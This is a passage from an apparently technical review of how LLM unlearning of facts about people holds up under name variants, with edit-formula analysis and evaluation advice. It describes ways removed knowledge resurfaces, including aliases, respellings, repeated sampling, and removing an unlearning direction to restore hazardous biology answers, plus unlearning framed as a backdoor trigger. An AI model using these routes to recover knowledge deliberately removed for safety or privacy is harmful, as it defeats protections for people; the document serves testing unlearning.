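Kaplan and colleagues found that only about 40% of misspelled words ended up closest to the correct word inside Llama 2, far below the accuracy that Tsuji and colleagues measured. The models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that a model can often answer correctly after only partly repairing a name.

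### The same text in unusual pieces

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested what happens when the spelling stays the same and only the tokens change. They took three chat models and 20 benchmarks and split the text of each question in two unusual ways. One was a random choice among all the splits finer than the normal one. The other cut the text into single characters. Two of the benchmarks are close to the questions in unlearning tests: WikidataQA, in which the model completes factual statements, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The scores show the percentage of correct answers:

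| Model | Questions | Normal tokens | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | WikidataQA | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| | TriviaQA | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | WikidataQA | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 76.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | WikidataQA | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 70.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

Qwen kept most of its factual knowledge even when every letter was a separate token, while OLMo lost around half of its correct answers on TriviaQA. Accuracy generally fell as the tokens got smaller. Since the researchers split the whole question, changing only the tokens of a name should usually lower accuracy less, though they did not test this.

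The results depend on the model having been trained to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues also tried base models, which have only learned to continue text. When given a question split into single characters, these models often produced nonsense with spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although parts of it were relevant.

The reason seems to be that models mistake an unusual split for a misspelling. Both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 could repeat more than 90% of oddly split words correctly. But when the researchers asked them to pick out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly split, the models scored close to chance (48% and 56%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model imitates the errors it seems to see, while the chat model answers normally. In a test of unlearning, then, garbled output from a base model is weak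 evidence of whether the facts are still there.

### Names in other scripts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, come closest to testing whether models recall facts when a name is written in another script. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages that use eight scripts. Then they replaced only the subject's name in the question with its English form. A Japanese question about the capital of France, for example, contained "France" in Latin letters.

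Averaged over all the languages, this raised the share of correct answers from 71 to 75% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and from 73 to 75% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, improved more, from 43 to 54%. The improvement was largest for scripts such as Cyrillic, Arabic and Chinese. The averages understate the effect of the script because they include languages that already use Latin letters, where using the English form often changes little. Some of the facts are also not about people. Still, the local form of the name was evidently enough for the multilingual models to recall most of the facts they had learned.

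Script also matters in tests that change the language of the whole question. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), a benchmark for how well knowledge carries over between languages, scores were generally much higher between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, scored 100 from German to Indonesian but 23.5 from Portuguese to Japanese. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that knowledge learned in English reaches other Latin-script languages for a wide range of facts, including citizenship. Fewer kinds of facts carried over to languages in other scripts, though these included which company made a product.

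A model that answers correctly in another language may have learned the fact from text in that language rather than from English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests this by removing chosen facts from the Persian text used to train a model further. The model then carried over only a small fraction of what it had learned in English, mostly for subjects that are frequent in English text. For rare subjects it did little better than chance. The difference in script is one possible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The finding suggests that a model that knows an obscure person under a Persian name may well have learned about that person from Persian text.

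Gopal and colleagues' results look much worse than Liu and colleagues', partly because their task is harder. The model has to connect two different names for a person, and both may be in Devanagari. With English questions, Qwen2.5 accepted 56.3% of true pairs in Latin letters but only 28.2% in Devanagari. With Marathi questions, its acceptance rate fell from 35.1% to 8.5%. For a subset of these people, with names in Malayalam script and questions in Malayalam, it accepted 5.3% of true pairs. Names of Indian origin did no better in Devanagari than foreign ones.

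The gap varies between models. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, fell from 68.1% to 27.7% when the questions were in English. Sarvam-M, a model of the same size and family adapted to Indian languages, fell only from 87.6% to 82.7%. The two start from slightly different versions of Mistral, so Sarvam-M's extra training may not explain all of the difference.

Converting the names to Latin letters by machine did not reliably help. The customary Latin spelling restored performance completely, but machine output such as "naremdra modi" did not, although it is 92% identical to the customary form. In RedirectQA, by contrast, small changes in spelling did little harm. The likely reason is that people use the spellings in Wikipedia's redirects, so a model has probably seen many of them, whereas hardly anyone writes "naremdra modi". RedirectQA may therefore overestimate how well a model copes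 with a new misspelling.

### What to expect from each kind of variant

A good chat model should recall most of the same facts about a person when the name is split into different tokens. On WikidataQA, Qwen kept about 91% of its score and Llama 84% when the whole question was split randomly, and splitting only the name should preserve more. If an unlearned Qwen model gives no facts under an unusual split, the split is unlikely to be the cause. That inference is less safe for OLMo 2, which kept only 61%, and unsafe for base models.

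Small spelling changes should differ a lot in how much they reduce recall. Dropping an accent or a full stop should have very little effect, and a common misspelling somewhat more. A new typo could have any effect from none to blocking recall, depending on which letter it changes and whether the result looks like someone else's name. A test that uses only Wikipedia's misspellings would probably find more recall than one that uses random typos, both before and after unlearning.

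Nicknames, birth names and pseudonyms should have the lowest baseline among the variants in Latin letters, perhaps below the 60% that the Pythia pilot found for all its variants combined. Larger models should often do better. For the 13 models tested on RedirectQA, charts by Nishida and colleagues show how often aliases and abbreviations worked when the canonical name did, and an unlearning test on one of those models could use that figure as its baseline. A full name that contains the canonical one should work best. A rarely used pseudonym may retrieve no facts, while a nickname that is more common than the official name could retrieve more than the canonical name does.

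When a name is written in another script, the model's training matters at least as much as the name. A famous person's usual name in Cyrillic or Devanagari should bring out many of the facts a multilingual model has learned about them, and it should bring out fewer from a model trained mostly on English. An alias in another script is harder because both the name and the script are unfamiliar. Machine-made Latin spellings should work badly even for famous people, so their failure to bring out facts would be poor evidence that the facts were removed.

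## Why would forgetting learned on one spelling reach another, or miss it?

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn Warren Buffett with a forget set that always calls him "Warren Buffett". Before unlearning, the model could answer the same questions when they called him "warren buffett" or "Warren Edward Buffett". Research on how models process names supports opposite predictions about whether the forgetting will reach these other forms.

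One prediction is that forgetting learned on one spelling carries over to others. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, edits MLPs that, by its account, process a name only after earlier layers have assembled it. If two variants of a name produce the same entity representation, every later layer receives the same input from both. A change to those layers then can't affect one variant without the other, so training on both would be unnecessary.

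There are also three reasons to expect forgetting to miss many variants. First, training only adjusts how the model responds to the vectors that occur during training, and a variant's vector may be only loosely similar to them. Second, the change may act before the model combines the name's tokens. For example, fine-tuning can alter the stored vector for the token " Buffett", which the model never uses when the name is tokenized as "b·uff·ett". Third, the model may retrieve the facts differently when given a variant. If a model holds a separate copy of Pelé's birthplace under his full name, unlearning under "Pelé" could leave that copy intact.

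The layers a method changes partly determine which prediction holds. Words split into more pieces take more layers to merge, and different names for the same person or thing merge gradually across layers. Several of the methods below change layers between 3 and 8, where some variants have already merged with the canonical name and others have not.

### The share of an edit that a variant receives

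For ROME, we can calculate how much of a change reaches a variant. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat part of one MLP layer as a lookup table in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The first half of the MLP turns the vector at the name's last token into a vector called the key. A weight matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce the value, which carries facts about the person to later layers.

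To replace a fact, ROME first needs the key for the canonical name, k\*. It runs the name through the model after 50 short random prefixes and averages the resulting keys. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer. Last, it changes W so that k\* produces exactly v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

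Here W′ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that a row times a column gives a single number. The difference v\* − Wk\* is the intended change from the old matrix's output to the new value. C is a matrix estimated from the keys of a large sample of Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions are common among keys. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives those directions less weight.

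Now suppose that a user types a variant, whose key is k. Multiplying W′ by k gives

W′k = Wk + f · (v\* − Wk\*), where f = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The variant gets its old value, Wk, plus a fraction f of the intended change. For the canonical key, f is 1. The variant's spelling and number of tokens affect f only by changing its key, k.

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix, which has no effect, and both keys have length 1, so f is the cosine of the angle between them. Whether the old answer survives also depends on the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible answers. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a lead of 2.3 in logits as equivalent to a probability of about 90% for the leading answer.

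Suppose that, under the canonical name, the old answer scores 2.3 higher than a refusal before the edit and 2.3 lower afterwards. The edit has shifted the gap by 4.6, so under a variant that receives a fraction f of that shift, the old answer's lead is 2.3 − 4.6f. The table also shows a better-known fact, for which the old answer starts with a lead of 6 and the edit shifts the gap by 8.3. The percentages are the probability of the old answer if it and the refusal were the only possible answers.

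| Cosine with the canonical key | Old answer's lead, starting from 2.3 | Old answer's lead, starting from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (canonical name) | −2.30 (9%) | −2.30 (9%) |
| 0.9 | −1.84 (14%) | −1.47 (19%) |
| 0.7 | −0.92 (28%) | +0.19 (55%) |
| 0.4 | +0.46 (61%) | +2.68 (94%) |

So at a cosine of 0.4, the old answer still outranks the refusal in both cases, and at 0.7 it does so only for the better-known fact. In general, it stays ahead whenever

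f < a / (a + b)

where a is its lead before the edit and b is the refusal's lead afterwards under the canonical name. The threshold is 0.5 in the first column and 0.72 in the second.

A developer can lower the threshold by making the edit stronger. If the refusal ended up 6 ahead instead of 2.3, a fact with a starting lead of 2.3 would survive only under variants that receive less than 0.28 of the edit, so the variant at 0.4 would lose it too. The threshold also depends on how well the variant worked before the edit. If the old answer led by only 1 under the variant, 0.4 of the original edit would be enough to put the refusal ahead. A fact can therefore seem forgotten under a weak variant that received less than half of the change.

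The illustration assumes that later layers pass the change on in proportion, but in real models those layers may amplify or weaken it. The fraction can also exceed 1 or be negative, because real keys differ in length and can point in opposing directions.

Using the identity matrix for C also hides the fact that two names can have similar keys by an ordinary measure and still be unrelated under ROME. Suppose that keys had only two numbers, and that the canonical name and the variant had the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8. But if nearly all names have a first number around 3, that number does little to identify the person. With C = diag(9, 1), the average that these two keys would give, f is exactly 0 and the variant gets none of the edit. We therefore can't infer how large f is from the clusters that Sakata and colleagues found for different names of the same entity.

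The same formula applies to other people's names, where a large f means over-forgetting. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of their test subjects. For Michael Jordan, the closest key came from a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball star. They report similarities on a different scale, so these can't be converted into values of f.

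### How far rewording moves the keys

Yan and colleagues also measured f itself, for 100 subjects in Llama 2. They asked GPT-4o-mini for ten other ways to refer to each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", and calculated the similarity at layer 5, divided by the original name's similarity to itself. Rewording generally reduced this ratio from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Shuffling the subject's tokens had a similar effect.

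The keys also moved when the name stayed the same. With 512 tokens of unrelated text added to the prompt, f ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. This is another reason to change only the name in a test.

The team then used ROME and MEMIT to replace facts and checked how often the new answer came first. These are the results for Llama 2, on a set of deliberately false facts called CounterFact:

| Form of the subject | ROME | MEMIT |
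|---|---|---|
| Original name | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reworded | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Tokens in random order | 13.0% | 30.0% |
| Original name, long unrelated text added | 89.8% | 92.3% |

On a second set of questions, ROME's success fell from 92.1% to 44.4% with reworded subjects.

Under the threshold formula, a strong edit can succeed even when the fraction f is small, which could explain the 61% figure even though f is usually below 0.4. Yan and colleagues found that the edited values were much larger than the originals, which is consistent with this explanation. It would also explain why the edits nearly always survived the long unrelated text, even though f was sometimes only 0.2.

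These results alone don't prove that mismatched keys cause the failures, but a further experiment shows that they are at least part of the cause. The team trained a small add-on that moves the keys of reworded subjects towards k\*, without showing it the new answer. ROME's success rose from 61% to 88% on the rewordings used to train the add-on, and from 62.6% to 75.5% on others, so moving the keys was enough to make many of the failed edits work.

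It is less clear how well this applies to people's names after unlearning. The subjects include places and products, and a request for other ways to refer to something can return descriptions as well as names. The shuffled tokens aren't an alternative tokenization, since they spell a different string. The edits replaced one answer with a false one, whereas unlearning should produce a refusal or no answer. When the model doesn't give the new answer for a reworded subject, it may not give the old one either.

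### What changes with MEMIT

MEMIT finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old associations and all the new ones, whereas ROME forces k\* to produce exactly v\*. With a single edit in a single layer, even the canonical name therefore gets slightly less than the full change, and the variant still gets f times the canonical name's change. With many edits, a variant also gets small amounts of the changes meant for other names whose keys are similar to its own.

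The other difference, which probably matters more, is that MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in the model GPT-J) and calculates new keys at each one. The variant's share is roughly the average of its fractions in those layers. If f rose steadily from 0.3 in the first layer to 0.8 in the last as the two names merged, the variant would get about 0.55 of the change. ROME would give it between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on which layer the developer picked. This averaging may be why MEMIT did better with reworded subjects, though stronger edits could also explain it.

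### What to expect from other methods

**RMU** has no such formula because it trains the weights step by step, but its settings allow a rough prediction. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), it acts on the vectors at layer 7 and changes the weights only in layers 5 to 7. By then, a model like Llama has merged the tokens of most names that are a few tokens long, so another tokenization or a change of capitals should often lead to the same result. The result is less certain for a birth name that shares no words with the canonical name.

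RMU also pushes the vectors at every token of the forget text, not just at the name. A question that uses an alias might therefore still produce the random vectors if its other words are typical of that text. For example, the model could fail to answer a question about Berkshire Hathaway's chairman whatever name the question used. Common words should have less effect, since training on the retain set keeps their vectors close to the original ones.

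**Gradient ascent and NPO** often change all the layers of a model. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer's output for a variant in proportion to the ordinary overlap between the variant's vector and the training vector, without the correction by C⁻¹. In the two-number example, the variant would get 0.8 of the change instead of none. So this kind of training should reach more variants than ROME does, and also more people with similar names, unless the retain set counteracts it.

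Changing the late layers adds another way for forgetting to spread. The model can learn to make an answer less likely after a certain type of question, whoever the question is about. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, observed something like this in small models they had trained on 10,000 invented biographies. They used gradient ascent on questions about where some of the people worked. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20%, but it also fell by 25% on questions about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The models' ability to complete biographies of these other people fell by only 10%, so the damage was evidently tied partly to the question format and not to a name.

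The same experiment suggests that variants of famous names should leak more. Some biographies appeared ten times as often in training as others. After unlearning, the smallest model did about equally badly on questions about both groups, but it completed the frequent biographies correctly about 20 percentage points more often. In the formula above, the old answer probably starts with a larger lead when a fact is frequent, so a larger share of the change must reach a variant to erase that lead. Krishnan and colleagues didn't vary the names, so this is an inference.

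**Refusal training** could teach the model to refuse whenever it recognises the person, in which case an alias that reaches the same entity representation should also get a refusal. It could instead teach the model to refuse a certain kind of question, and then any name should get a refusal, including names of people the model ought to remember. If the model learns to refuse only when the person and the kind of question occur together, a variant might not trigger a refusal because the name no longer matches well enough.

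Refusal training probably leaves the facts in the model. In the biography experiment, it never reduced the accuracy of completions below 98%. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised the phrase "I don't know", which had not appeared in their earlier training.

### Unlearning as a trigger

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain word, the trigger, appears. They argue that unlearning does much the same by accident. The forget set acts as the poisoned data, its tokens become the triggers, and the misbehaviour is a random vector or a wrong answer. The knowledge stays in the model, but the model fails to use it when a trigger is present.

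To test this, they had Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, unlearn hazardous material about biology and computer security. They then took unrelated multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The right option stayed in place, so a model that had kept its general knowledge should have done about as well as before. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give about 25%:

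| Model | Normal questions | With the inserted term |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 53.7 | 40.8 |

Before unlearning, one irrelevant term made the questions slightly easier, perhaps because the model could rule out an absurd option. After unlearning, the term caused large losses, and NPO brought the model close to guessing.

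Another of their tests supports the idea that the knowledge is still there. They compared the unlearned model's internal vectors with the original model's, found the direction that unlearning had added, and removed it. For RMU, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, close to the original model's 64.5%. An ordinary user couldn't do this, because it requires access to both models' weights.

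In the mathematical version of the trigger account, the trigger is the model's internal vector for the forget text, so a misspelling or nickname with a similar vector at the relevant layer should set it off too. The account therefore fits either of the two predictions about names, and the outcome again depends on how similar the vectors are. If each trigger were instead an exact string of tokens, a misspelling or nickname would avoid it and bring the facts back.

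Some of the results suggest that the triggers aren't exact strings. Phrases closer in meaning to the forget documents did more damage than other phrases from the same documents. After unlearning with RMU, Llama 3 also answered only 34.7% of ordinary college biology questions correctly, compared with 60.4% when noise was added to the training to make the model less sensitive to triggers. These questions had no inserted forget terms, so the related subject matter was apparently enough to trigger the damage.

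For the main test, the body of the paper gives the inserted term as "SARS-CoV-2", but the appendix and the printed example have "SARS-CoV-19". If "SARS-CoV-19" is correct, the team accidentally used a variant of the term in the forget set, and that variant still worked as a trigger. This is too uncertain to count as evidence.

The experiments are a limited guide to names because they concern hazardous topics rather than people and include no deliberate test of respelled forget terms. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers changed only a few layers. Unlearning also made the models more vulnerable to other kinds of disruptive prompts, so some of the losses may reflect general fragility rather than a specific trigger.

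### Predictions by method

The table below combines these arguments. Its entries are predictions, not results. They assume that the model could recall the facts from the variant before unlearning, and that all the names lead to one shared set of facts. If the model stores a separate copy of the facts for a nickname, any of the methods could miss that copy.

| Method | Same string, different tokens | Small spelling change | Nickname or birth name | Another script |
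|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Mostly carries over, less so for names in many pieces | Varies widely | Often misses | Often misses |
| MEMIT | Mostly carries over | Varies, but better than ROME | Often misses, but less than ROME | Often misses |
| RMU | Mostly carries over | Mostly carries over if the name stays recognisable | Varies with the other words in the question | Varies, and misses more if the whole question changes language |
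| Gradient ascent or NPO | Mostly carries over | Mostly carries over, with a risk to similar names | Partly carries over, mainly in familiar question formats | Partly carries over, less if the whole question changes language |
| Refusal training | Carries over in questions, often misses in other formats | Same, but some refusals may come from not recognising the name | Varies in questions, often misses in other formats | Varies in questions, often misses in other formats |

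## How can a test tell leftover knowledge from guessing?

Suppose an unlearned model still gives Pietro Mennea's nationality as Italian but gets his sport wrong. It may have kept one fact about the sprinter, or it may have guessed the nationality from his name. If it refuses to answer a question about "Pietro Menea", it may have forgotten him, or it may not have recognised the misspelling. To separate these cases, a tester needs results from both the model before unlearning and a model with no knowledge of the person.

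### A procedure for testing names

1. Collect variants of the person's name and sort them by kind: different tokens, small spelling changes, nicknames and birth names, other scripts. Wikipedia's redirects, which RedirectQA uses, are one source. Drop any variant that is also someone else's usual name.
2. Write questions with short, specific answers, such as a date or an employer. Change only the name between versions.
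3. Put every version to the original model, and keep those it answers correctly.
4. Put the same versions to the unlearned model, with the same settings.
5. Put them to a control model that never learned about the person. If no such model exists, ask the same questions about made-up people with similar names.
6. Report each kind of variant separately, and count refusals apart from wrong answers.

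### Residual recall, given earlier recall

The main result is the share of earlier correct answers that survive:

R = (versions answered correctly both before and after unlearning) / (versions answered correctly before)

Some of the surviving answers may be guesses. If C is the control model's score on those same versions, the share that guessing can't explain is

K = (R − C) / (1 − C)

K is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the control and 1 if it has lost nothing. The invented example below uses 100 questions for each variant and assumes that no wrong answer became right.

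| | Birth name | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Right before unlearning | 20 | 80 |
| Still right afterwards | 16 | 24 |
| Raw rate, out of 100 | 16% | 24% |
| R | 80% | 30% |
| Control's score on the same versions (C) | 5% | 25% |
| K | 79% | 7% |

Unlearning has barely affected what the model recalls under the birth name. The misspelling has a higher raw rate of correct answers, but most of them could be guesses. The birth-name result is imprecise, because 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92%.

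The starting level also matters when comparing published scores. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 could answer, and used the same questions to test Phi-3, a smaller model that could answer fewer of them. After gradient ascent, Llama 3's score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 31.6, and Phi-3's fell from 47.4 to 14.3. The final scores alone make forgetting look more than twice as effective in Phi-3, but they are 41% and 30% of the starting scores, a much smaller difference.

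A model can guess a correct answer before unlearning, then get the same question wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. If the model samples its answers, the tester can run the original model twice, select the questions it answers correctly in the first run, and use the second run to see how many it gets right again without unlearning.

### Control models and made-up names

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained one model on all the authors and a control, the retain model, on everything except the forget set. Because the authors are fictional, the retain model can't have learned about the missing ones elsewhere.

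To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, they calculate a truth ratio for each question:

T = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(right answer, reworded)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and length is the number of tokens in the answer. A low T means that the model gives the right answer a relatively high probability. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' distributions of T. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means that the test doesn't detect a difference between the models. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that the result depends heavily on which version of the right answer the test uses.

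Control models also show how high a score can be without any knowledge. Llama 2's answers had a word-overlap score of 0.364 before it was trained on the invented authors and 0.985 afterward. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets half of those right. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that a Gemma 2 model that had never seen the authors scored well over 63% on TOFU's multiple-choice questions. One question asked how Carmen Montenegro uses her "Chilean background", and a wrong option included a remark that it didn't fit her Chilean heritage, so a model could rule it out without knowing anything about her.

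Nobody is likely to retrain a large model just to obtain a control for a real celebrity. Made-up names are an easier substitute. Each should suggest the same nationality, gender and period as the real name and have about as many tokens. For example, a tester can ask about "Paolo Mennari" and count how often the model gives answers that are true of the sprinter Pietro Mennea. If the model answers "Italy" for most such names, "Italy" is poor evidence that it remembers Mennea. This control is imperfect because a model may refuse to answer about an unfamiliar name but guess about one that seems familiar.

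### False signals

TOFU's names contain hints by design, because Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to base each one on the fictional author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. One answer in the dataset, reprinted in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), says that the name "Takashi Nakamura" reflects the author's birth in Tokyo and his gender. In an example from *SAUL* (2026), a model that had unlearned the Kuwaiti author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti invented the name "Leila Al-Sabah" and said it came from her birthplace, gender and year of birth. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses language models to predict nationality from names. Exact dates and employers therefore make better test questions than birthplaces, which a model may be able to guess from the name.

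A shortened or misspelled name may lead a model to give facts about someone else, some of which may also happen to be true of the target. One model, for example, gave Warren Buffett's birthday for "Warren G. Harding". Testers can guard against this by including a question whose correct answer differs between the target and any likely namesake.

If a tester asks for Stevie Wonder's surname at birth but calls him "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", the model only has to copy the answer from the question. His stage name doesn't reveal the answer, so testers need to check every name variant against every answer. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) instructs its automated judge to count a leak only if the fact matches the correct answer, is absent from the question and would be hard to guess from it.

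Testing the original model shows whether an unfamiliar spelling, such as "Michael Joordan", already caused refusals before unlearning. Unlearning may also make a model more likely to refuse questions about any oddly spelled name. Testing it on misspelled names of people it should remember would reveal this.

Counting refusals separately from wrong answers can change a test's conclusion. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested a Llama 3 model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through a form of gradient ascent. The model got only 1% of multiple-choice questions about computer security right, but it got 51% right among those it answered, compared with 47% for the original model. The low score therefore came almost entirely from missing answers. After RMU on a set of biology articles, the model got 34% of the questions it answered right, closer to the 25% expected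 from guessing among four options. Accuracy on answered questions can overstate the knowledge of a model that answers only when it is sure, so a tester should also report accuracy on all questions.

### One answer or many

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Chat services often sample from the likely tokens instead, so the same question can get different answers. If unlearning has only made the right answer the second most likely, repeated sampling will reveal it even though greedy decoding may never do so.

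Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from a small Llama 3.2 model. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would contain the right fact:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
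| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff, the team's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Much of the apparent leakage must be guessing or lenient scoring, because the model that never saw the forgotten authors also reached 62.2%. The team, however, treats the rise in leakage with more answers as evidence that unlearning fails. NPO stayed above this control model, and BLUR-NPO stayed below it. RULE-GradDiff fell so far below it that the model must be avoiding answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess. This avoidance protects the facts but doesn't make the model behave like one that never learned them.

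An unlearned model can still leak individual facts when its average score is below the control's. When testers asked which field the invented author Ji-Yeon Park writes about, the most revealing of the control's 128 answers was "psychology". The BLUR-NPO model also said "psychology" when it answered once, but its 128 answers included the correct one, "leadership". Testers should therefore compare the models question by question.

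### Average or worst case

A tester who tries 20 variants of a name must decide how to combine the results. The average gives the bypass rate, the share of variants that still bring out the fact. It describes ordinary use reasonably well if common variants count for more than rare ones. Under a worst-case score, the fact counts as remembered if any variant brings it out. This suits someone who wants a private fact gone, since one working nickname is enough to expose it. Singh and colleagues use a worst-case score for rewordings of whole questions.

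Suppose that each of the 20 variants leaks 5% of the time. If the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The worst-case score has to come from the actual answers rather than from average leak rates, because the results for different variants of a name aren't independent. The variants share letters, tokens and often part of their internal representation. If the same 5% of facts leaked under every variant, the worst-case score would also be only 5%. If every question had the control's average leak rate of 16.9%, eight answers would give a 77% chance of a leak, but the measured figure in the sampling results above was 38%. Some questions are easy to guess and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts often succeed on the same questions.

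Worst-case scoring also raises the score of a model that has forgotten nothing. In tests by Singh and colleagues with 15 rewordings per question, it increased the original Llama 3.2 model's score by 31% and the scores of unlearned models by up to 43%. The original model and the control therefore need the same scoring as the unlearned model.

More variants also mean more chances to leak, which makes it unfair to compare 50 misspellings with five nicknames. The formula that Reisizadeh and colleagues use for sampled answers can correct for this. If c of n variants leak, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one leak is

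1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 20 misspellings leak, a random five would include a leak 45% of the time, and the tester can compare that figure with the result for five nicknames.

For people the model should remember, an average score is more suitable than a worst-case score. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) explains that some rewordings of a question lead to different but equally valid answers, which a worst-case score would penalise. Similarly, if the model fails on one obscure misspelling of a name, that doesn't prove over-forgetting.

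### The question format can change the verdict

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use the term "form-dependent bias" for forgetting that works mainly in the format used for training. They asked Llama 3 about 200 famous people in four formats and measured the probability it gave to the right answer. The table shows how much that probability fell after unlearning, as a share of its original value:

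| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Refusal training looks best of the three on direct questions and worst on fill-in-the-blank sentences. Guessing explains part of the weak multiple-choice result, because a model that knows nothing would still assign each of four options a probability of about 25%. Subtracting that 25% from the scores before and after unlearning increases the drop from 20% to 31% for gradient ascent, but only from 6% to 9% for refusal training.

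Letter-by-letter answers are especially relevant to tokenization because they spell out the same answer in different tokens. Ye and colleagues infer that gradient ascent and NPO mostly suppress the particular tokens seen in training. In a Mistral model, gradient ascent cut the letter-by-letter score by 55%, but it also cut the score for people the model should have remembered by 42%, so much of the drop was general damage.

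Even joining two questions in one prompt can change the outcome. *Position* (2024) gives an example in which a prompt asked about one forgotten author and one remembered author. One unlearned model refused both questions, and another answered both. To measure the effect of a name, a tester should keep the format fixed, then repeat the comparison in other formats.

### Do existing benchmarks include name variants?

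TOFU was not built to test name variants. Its prompt to GPT-4 requires the author's full name in each question, and the invented authors have no established nicknames. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends TOFU to 174 languages and adds 52,916 question variants of up to 25 types, including an unchanged control. But its printed example of a grammatical change keeps the name "Elvin Mammadov" in both versions. Translation may put a name into another script, but it also changes the rest of the question.

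RWKU's synonym attack allows aliases, but the main results combine it with eight other types of attack, so aliases have no separate score. Later studies can also leave out the attacks. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, evaluates ten RWKU targets with 164 fill-in-the-blank and 131 direct questions. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearned models with a retrained one, but its questions about private details in Enron emails follow a single template with one slot for the person's name.

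A much cleaner test could use invented authors. A researcher could give half of them a pen name in the training text, then unlearn them all under their full names. The retain model would show how often a model guesses, and the authors without a pen name would show how the unlearned model treats a name it has never seen.

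## Does forgetting hold when the same name is split into different tokens?

Baser and colleagues found that edits to a model's facts often fail when the same text is split into different tokens. They changed facts in five models, then gave the models the same prompts in unusual tokens. On average, the models gave the old answer to 38.6% of the unusual versions. A different split should be the easiest kind of variant for forgetting to cover, because the letters don't change and a good chat model recalls mostly the same facts from either version.

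The researchers got this figure by splitting whole sentences, not names alone. Most of the methods they tested also replace one fact with another instead of removing what a model knows about a person.

### How the test worked

The results cover only two model families. Four of the five models are from the Llama family (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Tulu 3, which is built on Llama) and have 8 billion parameters. The fifth is OLMo 2, with 13 billion.

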